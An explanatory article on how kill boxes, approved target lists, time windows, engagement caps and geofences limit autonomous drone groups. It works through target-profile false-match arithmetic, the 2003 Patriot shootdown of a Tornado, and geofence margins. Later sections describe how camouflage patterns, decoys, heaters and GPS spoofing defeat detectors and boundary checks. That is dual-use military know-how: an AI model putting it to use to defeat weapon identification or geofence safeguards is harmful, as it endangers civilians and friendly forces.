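# Kill boxes, approved target lists and geofences as limits on autonomous drone groups

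## What is a kill box, and what else is fixed before drones are launched?

A kill box is a three-dimensional area in which, for a set period, military forces may attack surface targets with little further coordination. Planners created the first ones in the late 1970s to coordinate attacks by crewed aircraft and artillery. Commanders can combine a kill box with other limits set before launch, such as a list of approved targets, a time window and a cap on the number of attacks. For a drone, they can also set a geofence, a boundary stored in the software that changes or stops the drone's behaviour when crossed.

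These limits matter more as armed forces build drones that can find and attack targets without a pilot's help. If jamming cuts the radio link, the commander's decisions before launch may be the last human decisions that affect a strike. The authorization is the set of limits the commander approves before launch. It covers the targets, the area, the time window, the maximum number of engagements, and who may change any of these. An engagement is one attack on one target, from the decision to strike to the impact.

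### The steps of an attack

US forces divide an attack into six steps, called the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A sensor detects something, and an operator or a program works out what it is and where. Somebody keeps it in view, decides whether to attack it and with what, attacks, and then checks the result.

*Joint Fire Support* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2019) sets out several checks between first detecting an object and firing on it. Combat identification classifies the object as friend, enemy, neutral or unknown. Before firing, forces must also have positive identification, which is reasonable certainty that the object is a lawful military target, based on visual recognition, electronic emissions, friend-or-foe systems and similar evidence. In target validation, staff or crew check that the target still serves the commander's objectives, that its location is correct,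 and that striking it complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when and against whom a force may fire. Someone must also have the authority to engage. This authority starts with the joint force commander, who can delegate it down the chain of command. For targets that turn up at short notice, a single aircrew may hold it and carry out every step alone.

A drone group spreads these steps over several machines. Here the term means several armed or sensing drones that share one mission and divide the work. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, uses "drone swarm" for much the same thing, drones with a shared objective that adjust their behaviour according to messages from one another. He distinguishes this from "drones en masse", where people coordinate all the movements, either live or by programming them beforehand. Some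 drones in a swarm may carry weapons, while others carry only sensors, relay messages or serve as decoys. So one drone may find an artillery gun, a second pass on its position and a third hit it. Any cap on the number of attacks then has to apply to the whole group, because each drone may have a record only of its own attacks.

### Sent at a target, or left to select one

Most guided weapons go where a person has directed them. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by when the target is chosen. A person chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target, or a specific group of targets, before activating it. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon system, it selects and engages a target that nobody designated beforehand.

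The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is not always clear. The CBU-105, an air-dropped dispenser that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small submunitions, each of which uses laser and infrared sensors to select an armoured vehicle. No person decides which submunition hits which vehicle. The Department of Defense nonetheless classes the weapon as semi-autonomous, because a person selected the group of vehicles and the submunitions fall within an area of roughly 1,500 by 500 feet. On this view, the classification depends on how much a person decided beforehand, and little is left to decide when the area is small and known to contain a column of tanks.

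The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, left far more to be decided after launch. In the 1991 Gulf War, mobile missile launchers had fired and then driven off to hide, and the system's developers wanted a weapon that could hunt them. It could fly out 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and destroy anything whose signature matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but defence officials declined to field it, Work writes, because they judged the risk of unintended engagements too high, especially as the search area grew or the mission ran longer. A data link to an operator would have helped, but it would have added cost and given an enemy something new to attack.

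Work names three restraints that US designers and commanders have placed on such weapons: a library of permitted target types, the size of the search area and the duration of the search. He says people often call the search area a "kill box". This use of the term is looser than the doctrinal one, and the two are easily confused.

### What a kill box permits

The current manual, the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), has restricted distribution, but the core of the doctrine is public. The Joint Chiefs set it out in an appendix, and the U.S. Air Force's *Counterland Operations* (2020) repeats it almost word for word and adds some detail on command.

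Kill boxes are a type of fire support coordination measure. These measures are lines and areas on a map that determine where units may fire and whom they must ask first. Permissive measures speed up attacks. The simplest is the free-fire area, where any weapon system may fire without further coordination with the headquarters that set it up, and where pilots can also jettison bombs. Restrictive measures, such as no-fire areas, provide protection. Neither fires nor their effects are allowed in a no-fire area unless the headquarters that set it up approves a particular mission. A unit under attack from inside the area may also fire back with the least force it needs.

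A kill box is both permissive and restrictive. It lets aircraft attack surface targets inside it without further coordination with the commander who established it, and without terminal attack control, the procedure in which a qualified controller directs each aircraft and clears it to release weapons. It also keeps out aircraft and ground units that have no part in the operation, and sets height limits to keep the participating aircraft clear of friendly shells. The Joint Chiefs stress that a kill box is "a measure, not a mission", so opening one does not order anyone to attack.

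Kill boxes are either blue or purple. *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008) describes a blue kill box as one that permits air-to-surface fires without further coordination. A purple kill box also lets artillery and rockets fire into it, usually with an altitude restriction on the aircraft and a limit on how high the shells can arc.

Each kill box also has set start and end times. A sample label in FlyAndWire's *Kill Boxes Part II* (2025) lists the box's type (blue), its serial number (050), the headquarters that established it, and the times of establishment and cancellation (0600 to 1000 on one August morning). The guide is written for flight-simulation players and paraphrases the manual, so it carries less weight than the doctrine itself. While the box exists, commanders can close all or part of it. In a closed box, according to FlyAndWire's *Kill Boxes Part III* (2025),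 nobody may fire without further coordination, though the airspace normally stays usable. Staffs plan some boxes in advance and set up others immediately when needed.

Planners can also restrict fire inside an open kill box. If a reconnaissance team is hiding in one corner, or a hospital stands there, they draw a no-fire area around it. Under Air Force rules, a restrictive measure inside a kill box always takes priority over the box. Staffs keep a no-strike list of protected objects and a restricted list of targets subject to special conditions. They are supposed to mark the entries on both lists as areas on the map, and the Joint Chiefs warn that civilians may die if they don't.

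### From traffic control to a licence to fire

*Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) traces the kill box to South Korea and West Germany in the late 1970s, where planners laid a grid over the map to control airspace quickly and coordinate bombers, fighters, attack helicopters and artillery. Accounts often begin later, as Neuenswander and colleagues' does, with the 1991 Gulf War, when the idea was used on a large scale. Beyond the area where ground commanders controlled most of the fires, the air component divided the desert into cells about 30 nautical miles long and slightly narrower. Airmen known as killer scouts found targets in their assigned cells and kept arriving aircraft apart.

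For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Central Command's air staff labelled every cell in the theatre a kill box and split each one into nine "keypads" of 10 by 10 nautical miles. Aircraft attacked in open boxes, where land forces kept their shells below an agreed altitude. Anyone could use a closed box for any purpose. By then, "kill box" had come to serve as a location label, so a controller could direct a pilot to one to refuel.

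Reviews after the invasion cleared this up by recommending that aircraft be sent to a kill box only to attack targets. Some participants also found the name too barbaric, but it stayed. The first multi-service manual, in 2005, separated the kill box from the grid, made the box a fire support coordination measure and introduced the two colours. Since then planners have normally drawn boxes from the cells of a reference grid, though they can also define them by terrain, coordinates or a radius around a point. In 2006 the Secretary of Defense ordered a single worldwide grid, the Global Area Reference System, and the 2009 edition of the manual adopted it.

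The daily airspace control order announces such areas to the whole force. Fillman and DeFore report that the system that produces the order ran for more than 17 years on a message format with no code for the modern kill box. A 2021 test produced a workable standard, but it also confirmed that staff at every level still have to track by hand whether a given box is open or closed.

According to Fillman and DeFore, the only purpose of a kill box is to show that the components of a force have already coordinated with each other. The history that they and Neuenswander's group give does not cover how to recognize a target.

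### What the crew still has to do

For example, the crew of an attack jet over an open blue box might see a tracked vehicle with a long barrel at the edge of a wood. Because the box is open, they don't need to call the ground commander for permission, and they can trust that no friendly shell will come through their altitude. They must still establish that the vehicle is an enemy gun, not a friendly one or a wreck, that it is outside any no-fire area, and that the rules of engagement allow the shot. The Joint Chiefs write that designating a kill box "is not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area", and they use the same words for three other permissive measures, including the free-fire area. They also state that identification and validation remain mandatory for targets that appear at short notice, when the whole sequence may take minutes.

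Friendly forces give this permission to each other, and it removes the need for a radio call. The people in the cockpit still have to judge the object on the ground. Doctrine could leave that judgement to them because there was always somebody in the cockpit, or at least at the other end of a working link.

A drone group that has lost its link gets the same benefit from an open box, but nobody in or near the box performs positive identification. The software compares sensor readings with a target profile, the sensor pattern that a weapon treats as a sign that a target is present. That comparison can do part of the identification, but it does not by itself cover validation, such as deciding whether the gun is still worth striking after its battery has stopped firing. Under Air Force doctrine, controllers should give crews who take on new targets in flight the latest friendly troop positions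 and no-strike lists. A pilot can also hear over the radio that a box has closed. A drone out of contact gets no such updates and has only the map and clock that its operators loaded before launch.

Some writers want to rely more on those stored limits. Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that jamming and the pace of fighting in Ukraine have made human approval of each attack unworkable as the main safeguard. He proposes that commanders classify every cell of the battlefield by risk, cap machine autonomy for each cell and time window, and load the result before launch. A suitably certified drone could then attack a defined type of target on its own in a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, but the cap would be lower in a cell with a hospital. He presents this as an extension of kill boxes and no-fire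 areas.

The no-fire area is a fair precedent for Carey's cells, since a commander draws it after judging what is there. The kill box is a weaker precedent, because opening one means that friendly forces have arranged to stay out of each other's way, not that the area has been found empty of civilians. Carey's cells would need that finding, and it would have to stay true for the whole window. Carey acknowledges that the hard part is classifying the cells correctly and keeping the classification current as the fighting shifts.

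### The five parts of an authorization

A kill box specifies an area and a time. An authorization for a drone group must specify more, because it has to cover some of the decisions a crew would have made during the mission.

Before launch, a commander can approve a named target list, meaning specific objects that people have individually identified and approved, or a target class, meaning a type of object, any instance of which may be attacked. Orders to aircrews often fall between the two. One sample tasking in Air Force doctrine reads "Destroy six T-90 main battle tanks, from the 123d Tank Regiment", which fixes the type, number and unit but leaves the crew to find six that match. Some taskings are looser. Crews on airborne alert may get only a priority list, such as artillery first and armour second, and the ground force sometimes asks for an attack on any enemy forces in a certain place.

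A geofence enforces the limit on area, and the size of the area largely determines how much the weapon may encounter that nobody foresaw. The time window also limits unforeseen encounters, because the commander's information goes out of date as guns move and civilians return. US policy since 2012, as Work quotes it, has called for weapons that complete their engagements within the time the commander intended, and that otherwise break off or seek human input.

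Public kill box doctrine does not set a maximum number of engagements, and neither does Carey's scheme. The question hardly came up with crewed aircraft, because each carries only a few bombs and its crew can stop attacking. A large drone group can carry many warheads, and without a cap the number of attacks depends on how many matches its sensors find.

The last of the five things fixed before launch is who may change the other four. For crewed aircraft, the air component commander may already delegate the power to retarget certain missions to a control centre nearer the front. Under Air Force doctrine, that commander should state clearly how much authority each subordinate element holds. For a drone group, this covers all retasking, meaning any change after launch to what a drone or group is doing or is allowed to do. Possible holders of that power include the commander, a lower-level operator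 and the group's own software. If the software may rewrite the target list or extend the area, the other four parts hold only until it does so. The broadest form of this power is operational discretion, the freedom to decide which targets to attack, where and when, across many engagements in pursuit of a mission's aim.

### Twelve drones and a battery of howitzers

We can compare these limits using a single invented case. A commander sends a group of 12 drones, some armed and some carrying only sensors, against self-propelled howitzers. These are artillery guns mounted on vehicles, so they can fire and drive away within minutes.

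| Part of the authorization | In the example |
|---|---|
| Targets | List version: six named howitzers. Class version: any "self-propelled howitzer" |
| Area | A zone of 5 km by 4 km |
| Time window | 40 minutes |
| Maximum engagements | 6 |
| Who may change these | Only the commander who approved them |

The zone covers 20 square kilometres, about an eighth of the area LOCAAS could search and nearly 300 times the area over which a CBU-105 scatters its submunitions. A second strike on a howitzer that survived the first counts as a second engagement, so in the list version the group cannot destroy all six guns if it misses once.

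Suppose nine howitzers are in the zone, six of them on the list. In the list version, the group may attack only those six. It can decide which drone strikes which gun and in what order, but people have picked every gun. If two of the six have left the zone, the group may attack only the remaining four. In the class version, all nine are open to attack, and the commander has approved all 84 possible combinations of six guns without picking any. The approval also covers a tenth howitzer that drives in after launch, even if nobody on the staff knew about it. A class order also needs some way to tell enemy guns from friendly ones, because Russia and Ukraine both field the same Soviet-designed models.

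Under Work's test, the list version is semi-autonomous and the class version is autonomous, even though the drones, zone and time limit are the same. This distinction holds only if the software can tell a listed howitzer from an unlisted one of the same model. If it can't, the list works as an order to attack that class of target.

A commander who expects jamming and wants the guns destroyed has a reason to approve the class, because guns move. If a reconnaissance drone saw a listed howitzer ten minutes before the group arrived, the gun could, at 30 kilometres an hour, now be anywhere within 5 kilometres of that spot. That is a circle of about 79 square kilometres, nearly four times the area of the zone, though roads and mud would narrow it in practice. The Air Force has planners update a mobile target's location until the attack, but a group that has lost its link cannot receive the update.

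## How does a machine match what it sees to an approved target list?

Once a drone has lost its link, its software has to find the approved howitzers by comparing its own sensor data with a target profile. A drone with a camera usually does this with a detector, a neural network trained on labelled pictures. The detector draws a box around each object in the image and gives it a label, such as "self-propelled howitzer", and a score for how well the object fits that label. If the score passes a threshold that people set before launch, the object counts as a match. The software can then check that the object is inside the zone, that the time window is still open and that the group has engagements left. If all three conditions are met, a drone attacks.

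If that threshold were set at complete certainty, the weapon would never hit anything, as Gubrud (2015), a critic of autonomous weapons, points out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. With a lower threshold, the weapon finds more of the howitzers but also mistakes more similar objects for them.

### What people have checked before launch

Each entry on a named target list is a particular object, such as a howitzer, that someone examined and approved as it stood at the time. Nobody has checked that the howitzer in the drone's camera view an hour later is the same one, so the software needs a way to match the two. The simplest way is to compare locations. If the list places a howitzer at the corner of a field and the detector finds a howitzer there, the software can treat it as the listed one. This method fails when the listed howitzer drives off and another of the same model parks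 nearby.

A signature unique to one object would be more robust. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) thought weapons might one day recognize an individual tank, ship or aircraft this way. Individual howitzers are hard to tell apart because guns of the same model look much alike from the air.

A commander who approves a target class judges that objects of that type are military targets and accepts an attack on any of them in the zone, although nobody has examined the individual objects. Michael Horowitz describes such a weapon in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Engineers train an algorithm on a very good set of images of, say, Russian tanks. The munition then flies to an area, switches on its seeker and searches for such tanks. Ukrainian forces have tested drones released into an area in much this way.

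A human crew could also follow a target list or class, but only the machine uses a target profile. A commander may approve "self-propelled howitzers", but the group will attack whatever matches the profile. People test the profile by running the detector on pictures or at a test range and counting how many targets it finds and how many other things it mistakes for targets. The results hold for the objects and conditions in the test.

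### When the pattern fits something else

Richard Moyes examined this gap in *Target Profiles* (2019), a discussion paper for Article 36, a British non-profit that works for public scrutiny of weapons. He starts by comparing what people specify when they use different weapons. A person using an artillery shell or an ordinary bomb chooses a time and place because they believe the target is there. With a mine, a missile-defence system or certain torpedoes, the person specifies a kind of thing, and the weapon applies force wherever and whenever its sensors detect a matching pattern, such as a weight, heat shape, sound or radar signature.

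Moyes's plainest example is the anti-personnel mine. It is meant for soldiers, but a typical one contains a spring that gives way under more than 10 kilograms, so a farmer or a cow can also set it off. An anti-vehicle mine that needs 150 kilograms has a narrower profile, though a civilian lorry still fits it. At the other extreme, a weapon programmed with the sounds of individual enemy ships would respond to very little else. But a narrow profile will miss a real target whose signature is slightly off. Moyes argues that a profile always only approximates what people intended, and that the difference is more likely to cause harm the longer the weapon runs and the more objects it encounters.

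He also describes a weapon that responds to the heat of vehicle engines. A commander releases it to destroy enemy armour in an area where civilians are also driving. If the weapon makes a single attack, its chance of hitting a military vehicle depends on how many civilian vehicles are around. The commander therefore has to know everything that fits the target profile, including objects nobody intends to attack, in order to weigh the likely harm to civilians against the military gain and to judge whether the weapon would strike military and civilian objects without distinction. If testers try the weapon only on armoured vehicles, they can't properly tell the commander that it attacks nothing else.

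Machine learning makes it harder to test for false matches. People may be unable to find out which features of an image trigger a match. The objects that trigger false matches may also look nothing like the target to a human, so testing a list of lookalikes may not reveal them.

### A radar in an area, a ship among others

The Israeli Harpy is the usual example of a weapon that attacks a class of targets. It is a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area and dives into its target. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), describes it in the brochure *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025) as a "fully autonomous" fire-and-forget weapon that searches for, identifies and attacks enemy radars. IAI says elsewhere that operators can launch it without knowing where those radars are. Operators assign the search area, and the target profile is a pattern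 of radio emissions. A newer model, the Harpy NG, can stay airborne for up to nine hours, according to a description cited in Jensen's *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020).

Scharre and Horowitz compare the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also homes on radar emissions. The Harpy has a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, so it can fly for at least 2.7 hours. The HARM covers 90 kilometres at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour and is in the air for about four and a half minutes. The crew launching a HARM must already know of a particular radar, or the missile will almost certainly run out of fuel before it finds a target. Scharre and Horowitz note that the sensor and algorithm in a loitering munition may be no more sophisticated than those in a guided missile. People make different decisions when using the two weapons because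 the flight times and search areas differ.

A radar transmission is a more selective pattern than weight or engine heat, since cars and tractors don't produce it, but it doesn't show who is standing next to the antenna. There is also little public evidence on how the Harpy performs without an operator. Its maker, IAI, advertises "unmatched mission success in combat" without giving an error rate. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 loitering munitions and note that it is unclear whether anyone has fielded the Harpy in an autonomous mode. Makers of most other loitering munitions say that an operator authorizes each strike.

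The American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) comes closer to using a named target list with one entry. *Anti-Ship Missile Prototype Successfully Conducts First Solo Test Flight* (2013), from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, describes an August 2013 test in which a B-1 bomber released the missile. The missile followed a planned route for about half the distance, switched to autonomous guidance, then detected a moving, uncrewed 260-foot ship and hit it with an inert warhead. Markoff (2014), in *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill*, adds that the missile was out of contact with its operators by then and had three ships to choose from.

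DARPA's announcement of the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) called it "autonomous", but DARPA's later programme page, *LRASM*, and the US Navy both call it "semi-autonomous". According to NAVAIR's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, the guidance software uses "less-precise target cueing data" to pinpoint a specific target. The missile therefore starts with only the ship's approximate location and has to find the right ship when it arrives.

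Scharre and Horowitz, much like Work, distinguish semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by whether a human has chosen the specific target or group of targets. Gubrud objects that this leaves out how the human specifies the target. The human might give a name, a type, a location, a description or a pattern of behaviour, and the looser the specification, the more the missile's software has to determine. Gubrud would call a weapon autonomous whenever it completes an engagement without further human action. Scharre and Horowitz reply that this definition would include a German torpedo of the Second World War that homed on propeller noise. Gubrud accepts this and writes that a treaty could exempt older weapons, but he would prefer it to list and define the kinds of autonomous weapon it does not ban.

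In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) group Harpy and LRASM together as weapons that make the final selection within limits people have already set. They think the main concern is whether such weapons work reliably. This is sensible, but reliability depends on the surroundings as well as the weapon. It is harder for a seeker to identify a warship in a shipping lane than to tell one from two other vessels in a test.

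Matching also gets harder with distance. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range* (2025) gives the first LRASM version a range of 200 to 300 miles and the new C-3 version about 1,000. If the missile flies at 550 miles an hour and the target ship sails at 20 knots, the ship can move about 12 miles during a 300-mile flight and about 42 during a 1,000-mile flight. The area where the ship might be is then 11 times as large and can hold many more ships that aren't the target. The C-3 can exchange information with military satellites, so an updated position could shrink that area, as long as the link works.

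### The Tornado that matched a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing its pilot and navigator. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

The Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home on radars such as the Patriot's own, were based on the many models available worldwide and were "very broad". When the Tornado began descending towards its base, its flight path met these criteria. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic friend-or-foe query, got no reply and fired. The board concluded that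 the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The profile also exempted anything that replied correctly to the encrypted query. The aircraft's encrypted transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the Patriot battery had not loaded it. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder therefore gave no reply, just as an enemy missile would. Moyes objects that exceptions of this sort, such as a rule against firing near a medical emblem, make people prove that they are protected, while the law presumes that things are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise. Drones that spare howitzers carrying a friendly beacon would have the same weakness as the Patriot, because they could kill a friendly crew whose beacon had lost power.

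The crew made the final decision and had about a minute to do it. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. They also could not see the wider air picture, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The board found that all of this contributed, along with the rules of engagement and the routing of aircraft, so the broad profile was one of several causes.

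In a 2026 paper on military AI, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation puts the time available at under ten seconds, citing a later account of the Patriot. The board's figure deserves more weight because the board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. Even a minute was too short for a crew who could not see what else was flying. A drone group without a communications link is just as isolated, and it has no crew who might decide to wait.

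### How many matches would be right?

A hypothetical case with the commander's 12 drones puts numbers on Moyes's engine-heat example. The drones have the class version of the order, and the zone of 5 by 4 kilometres now contains six howitzers, all hostile, and 300 other vehicle-sized objects, such as cars, tractors, lorries and wrecks. The drones examine each object once. At rates invented for this example, the software matches a real howitzer 90% of the time and wrongly matches 2% of the other objects.

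On average, the software will correctly match 0.9 × 6, or 5.4, howitzers and wrongly match 0.02 × 300, or 6, ordinary objects. Only 5.4 of the 11.4 matches, or 47%, are howitzers. The share is this low, even though the software wrongly matches only one ordinary object in 50, because there are 50 ordinary objects for every howitzer.

If *d* is the detection rate, *T* the number of targets, *f* the false-match rate and *N* the number of other objects, the share of matches that are correct is *dT* / (*dT* + *fN*). The table shows how this share changes when one variable changes at a time.

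| Situation | True matches | False matches | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 other objects, 2% false matches | 5.4 | 6 | 47% |
| 150 other objects | 5.4 | 3 | 64% |
| 30 other objects | 5.4 | 0.6 | 90% |
| 300 other objects, 0.2% false matches | 5.4 | 0.6 | 90% |
| Half the zone, with half the howitzers and half the other objects | 2.7 | 3 | 47% |

Engineers can raise the figure from 47% to 90% by making the software ten times less prone to false matches, or the commander can do it by choosing a zone with a tenth as many other objects in it. A target profile that works well enough over an empty ridge may be unacceptable over a village five kilometres away, so nobody can judge the target limit and the area limit separately.

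Shrinking the zone improves the odds only when the commander has some knowledge of where the targets are and draws the zone accordingly. Without that knowledge, halving the zone removes howitzers and tractors in equal proportion and leaves the odds unchanged, as the last row shows.

A named target list contains a lot of this kind of knowledge. Suppose the software accepts matches only within 100 metres of the last known positions of the six listed guns. Those six circles cover about 0.19 square kilometres, under 1% of the zone. If the other objects are spread evenly, about three of them fall inside the circles, and the expected number of false matches drops to 0.06. About 99% of matches would then be right, with the same detector. However, the software would miss any listed gun that had moved more than 100 metres.

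With a cap of six engagements, the group would hit about 2.8 howitzers and 3.2 other things if the drones attack matches in random order. The cap roughly halves the number of wrong strikes but doesn't change the chance that any given strike is wrong. A longer time window adds false matches wherever there is traffic. If a road brings in five new vehicles a minute, 40 minutes adds 200 objects and four false matches, and the share of correct matches falls to 35%.

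### Camouflage, decoys and unfamiliar ground

The calculation makes three assumptions that are unsafe in a war: the error rates from testing still hold in the zone, the software assesses each object only once, and nobody on the ground is trying to fool it.

A change of terrain alone can make a system's error rates worse. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for recognizing objects in drone and satellite imagery. It was trained on images from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When US forces used it to monitor refugee movements in Ukraine after the Russian invasion, it was of little use until engineers added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. The account is second-hand and includes no error rates, but it suggests that a 2% false-match rate measured in one country is a poor guide to the rate in another, and that training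 on local images can restore at least some of the lost accuracy.

Camouflage mostly makes it harder to tell one vehicle type from another. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a test set of real photographs of military vehicles under branches, netting and multi-spectral covers, including the PzH 2000, a German self-propelled howitzer. The vehicles are generally still clearly visible, but the covers hide the details that distinguish similar types. Six of the classes have a barrel, turret, hull and tracks in common. The photographs were taken close up from ground level, so a drone high above would have less detail to work with. A detector may find a vehicle under netting but mistake a howitzer for a tank, or the reverse. If camouflage cut the detection rate to 60% for six listed vehicles and the number of false matches stayed at six, only 3.6 of 9.6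 matches would be right, or 38%.

More training data should help, but good military images are hard to collect in large numbers. In the same study, the training set of uncamouflaged photographs has just 24 images for each of 15 vehicle classes. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested eight civilian detectors on a new European military dataset of aerial and ground-level images, to see whether they could make large military image sets unnecessary. It describes the recognition of military vehicles as still "a considerable challenge".

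Wood and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose makers advertise training on more than 800,000 frames. They calculate that this equals between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of video. Running time is a crude measure, since well-chosen stills contain far more variety than continuous film. But the number of frames is no better as evidence of reliability, because it doesn't show how many landscapes, seasons and lookalike vehicles the pictures cover.

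An enemy can also use camouflage designed to defeat the detection software. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) presents a method for generating such patterns for vehicles so that they also blend into the surroundings. *VFACamou* (2026) reports that similar patterns for people significantly reduced detection rates on several detectors. These patterns mainly lower the number of true matches.

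Decoys raise the number of false matches. A dummy gun is built to match the profile, so the 2% rate doesn't apply to it. If the enemy sets out ten decoys and the software matches them as often as it matches real howitzers, they add nine false matches, and the share of correct matches falls from 47% to 26%. Striking a plywood gun is less serious than striking a tractor with a driver, but it still uses up a warhead and one of the six engagements.

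Unlike a single missile, a drone group can have a second drone confirm each match. If the two drones made mistakes independently, the false-match rate would fall from 2% to 0.04%. The group would then expect 4.9 true matches and 0.12 false ones, so 98% of its matches would be correct. But drones with the same detector tend to make the same mistakes, so a decoy that fools the first will probably fool the second, even from another angle. A different sensor would be a better check. An infrared camera, for example, could detect a warm engine, which a plywood gun lacks. A heater inside the decoy could defeat this check.

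## How does a drone keep to a boundary in space and time?

Software can calculate exactly whether a point lies inside a zone if it has the right coordinates, whereas a detector's match is only probable. Before launch, operators load the corners of the zone as a polygon, usually with a minimum and maximum altitude, and the start and end of the time window. In flight, the software keeps estimating the drone's position, compares the estimate with the polygon, and uses an onboard clock to check the time window. If the drone comes too close to the edge or the time window ends, the software starts an action that people chose beforehand.

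NASA's Safeguard, a small device for keeping civilian drones inside approved airspace, is one of the best-documented examples. An operator loads one "stay-in" region and any number of "stay-out" regions, as Young, Dill and colleagues describe in *SAFEGUARD*. A kill box with no-fire areas inside it has the same layout.

Safeguard uses two methods to check whether a drone is inside a polygonal boundary. In ray casting, the software draws an imaginary line outward from the drone and counts how many edges of the polygon it crosses. The drone is inside if the number is odd and outside if it is even. The other method adds up how far the boundary turns around the drone. The total is a full circle if the drone is inside and zero if it is outside. A simpler check would do for a rectangle, but real zones may follow a river or bend around a village.

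The time limit is easier to enforce. A typical quartz clock gains or loses about 20 parts per million, or a twentieth of a second in 40 minutes. But an attack lasts until impact, so a drone that needs 30 seconds to reach its target has to start its last attack at least 30 seconds before the time window closes. The clock should also run independently of satellite signals during the mission, because interference with those signals could falsify the time as well as the drone's position.

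### The margin inside the line

A drone can't stop the moment it reaches a line. Safeguard therefore adds two lines inside the real limit, which NASA's engineers call the hard boundary. The "terminate" boundary lies a distance *ε* inside the hard boundary, where *ε* is the farthest the drone could travel after its motors lose power. The "warning" boundary lies further in, at a distance that depends on *ε* multiplied by a factor the operator chooses, which must be greater than 1.

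Both lines move as the drone's speed changes. Without wind or air resistance, a drone that loses power at a height of 30 metres reaches the ground in about 2.5 seconds. It lands about 5 metres further on if it was flying at 2 metres a second, and about 20 metres further on if it was flying at 8 metres a second.

An armed drone needs more room inside its boundary than an unarmed one. *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, by Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, lists nine criteria for a reliable geofence for civilian drones. One is to allow for high-energy parts that might fly over the boundary. On an armed drone, that allowance would have to cover the blast and fragments of the warhead.

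The software also has to check where the target is, because a drone well inside the zone may have its camera on a howitzer outside it. The software can calculate the howitzer's position from the drone's position, height and camera direction. Any error in the drone's position carries over to the estimate, and errors in the camera angle add to it. At one kilometre, an error of one degree shifts the estimate sideways by about 17 metres.

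A cautious designer would add these distances to get the margin, *m* = *p* + *s* + *w*, where *p* is the error in position, *s* the stopping distance and *w* the reach of the weapon's effects. For a given drone and speed, *s* and *w* stay roughly constant, but *p* can grow throughout the flight.

### What the drone does at the edge

Designers can choose among several actions, including holding position and turning for home. A drone that holds its position is still available if operators regain contact, but it uses up its battery, and its position estimate may get worse while it waits. A drone that turns for home depends on the same navigation that may have brought it to the wrong place.

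Disarming the warhead depends much less on the drone's position. A switch blocks the fuse, and the drone can then hold, return or land. If it crashes, somebody may find live explosives on the ground. Self-destruction can prevent that and keep the drone out of enemy hands, but it scatters fragments over whatever is below, so it is safe only where people have already judged an explosion acceptable.

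In his Lieber Institute article, Carey proposes that a drone drop to its "most restrictive mode" when it crosses a boundary or its time expires, and stay there until operators load new permission. An attack drone should disarm before it holds position, returns or lands, because a drone with a poor position estimate may do any of these in the wrong place.

### No radio link, but a trustworthy position

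Carey argues that place and time are practical limits under jamming because a drone can enforce them without receiving a message. Even without satellite signals, it can still estimate its position by inertial navigation, in which sensors measure its acceleration and turns, and software adds these up from the last known position.

Small measurement errors also add up, so the drone's estimate of its position slowly drifts from the true position. Carey accepts this but calls drift "a characterizable engineering quantity". Engineers can measure how fast a system drifts, and regulators can refuse to certify it for an area that needs more precision than it can maintain. That works as long as the drone's software detects that it has lost its outside reference.

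Interference can make a drone lose its true position without detecting the loss. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) distinguishes jamming, which drowns the satellite signal in noise until the receiver can no longer fix its position, from spoofing, which replaces the signal with a stronger counterfeit that the receiver accepts as genuine. A jammed drone can switch to inertial navigation and widen its margin from the boundary over time. Spoofing may lead a drone out of its zone while its software, working correctly on false coordinates, calculates that it is still inside.

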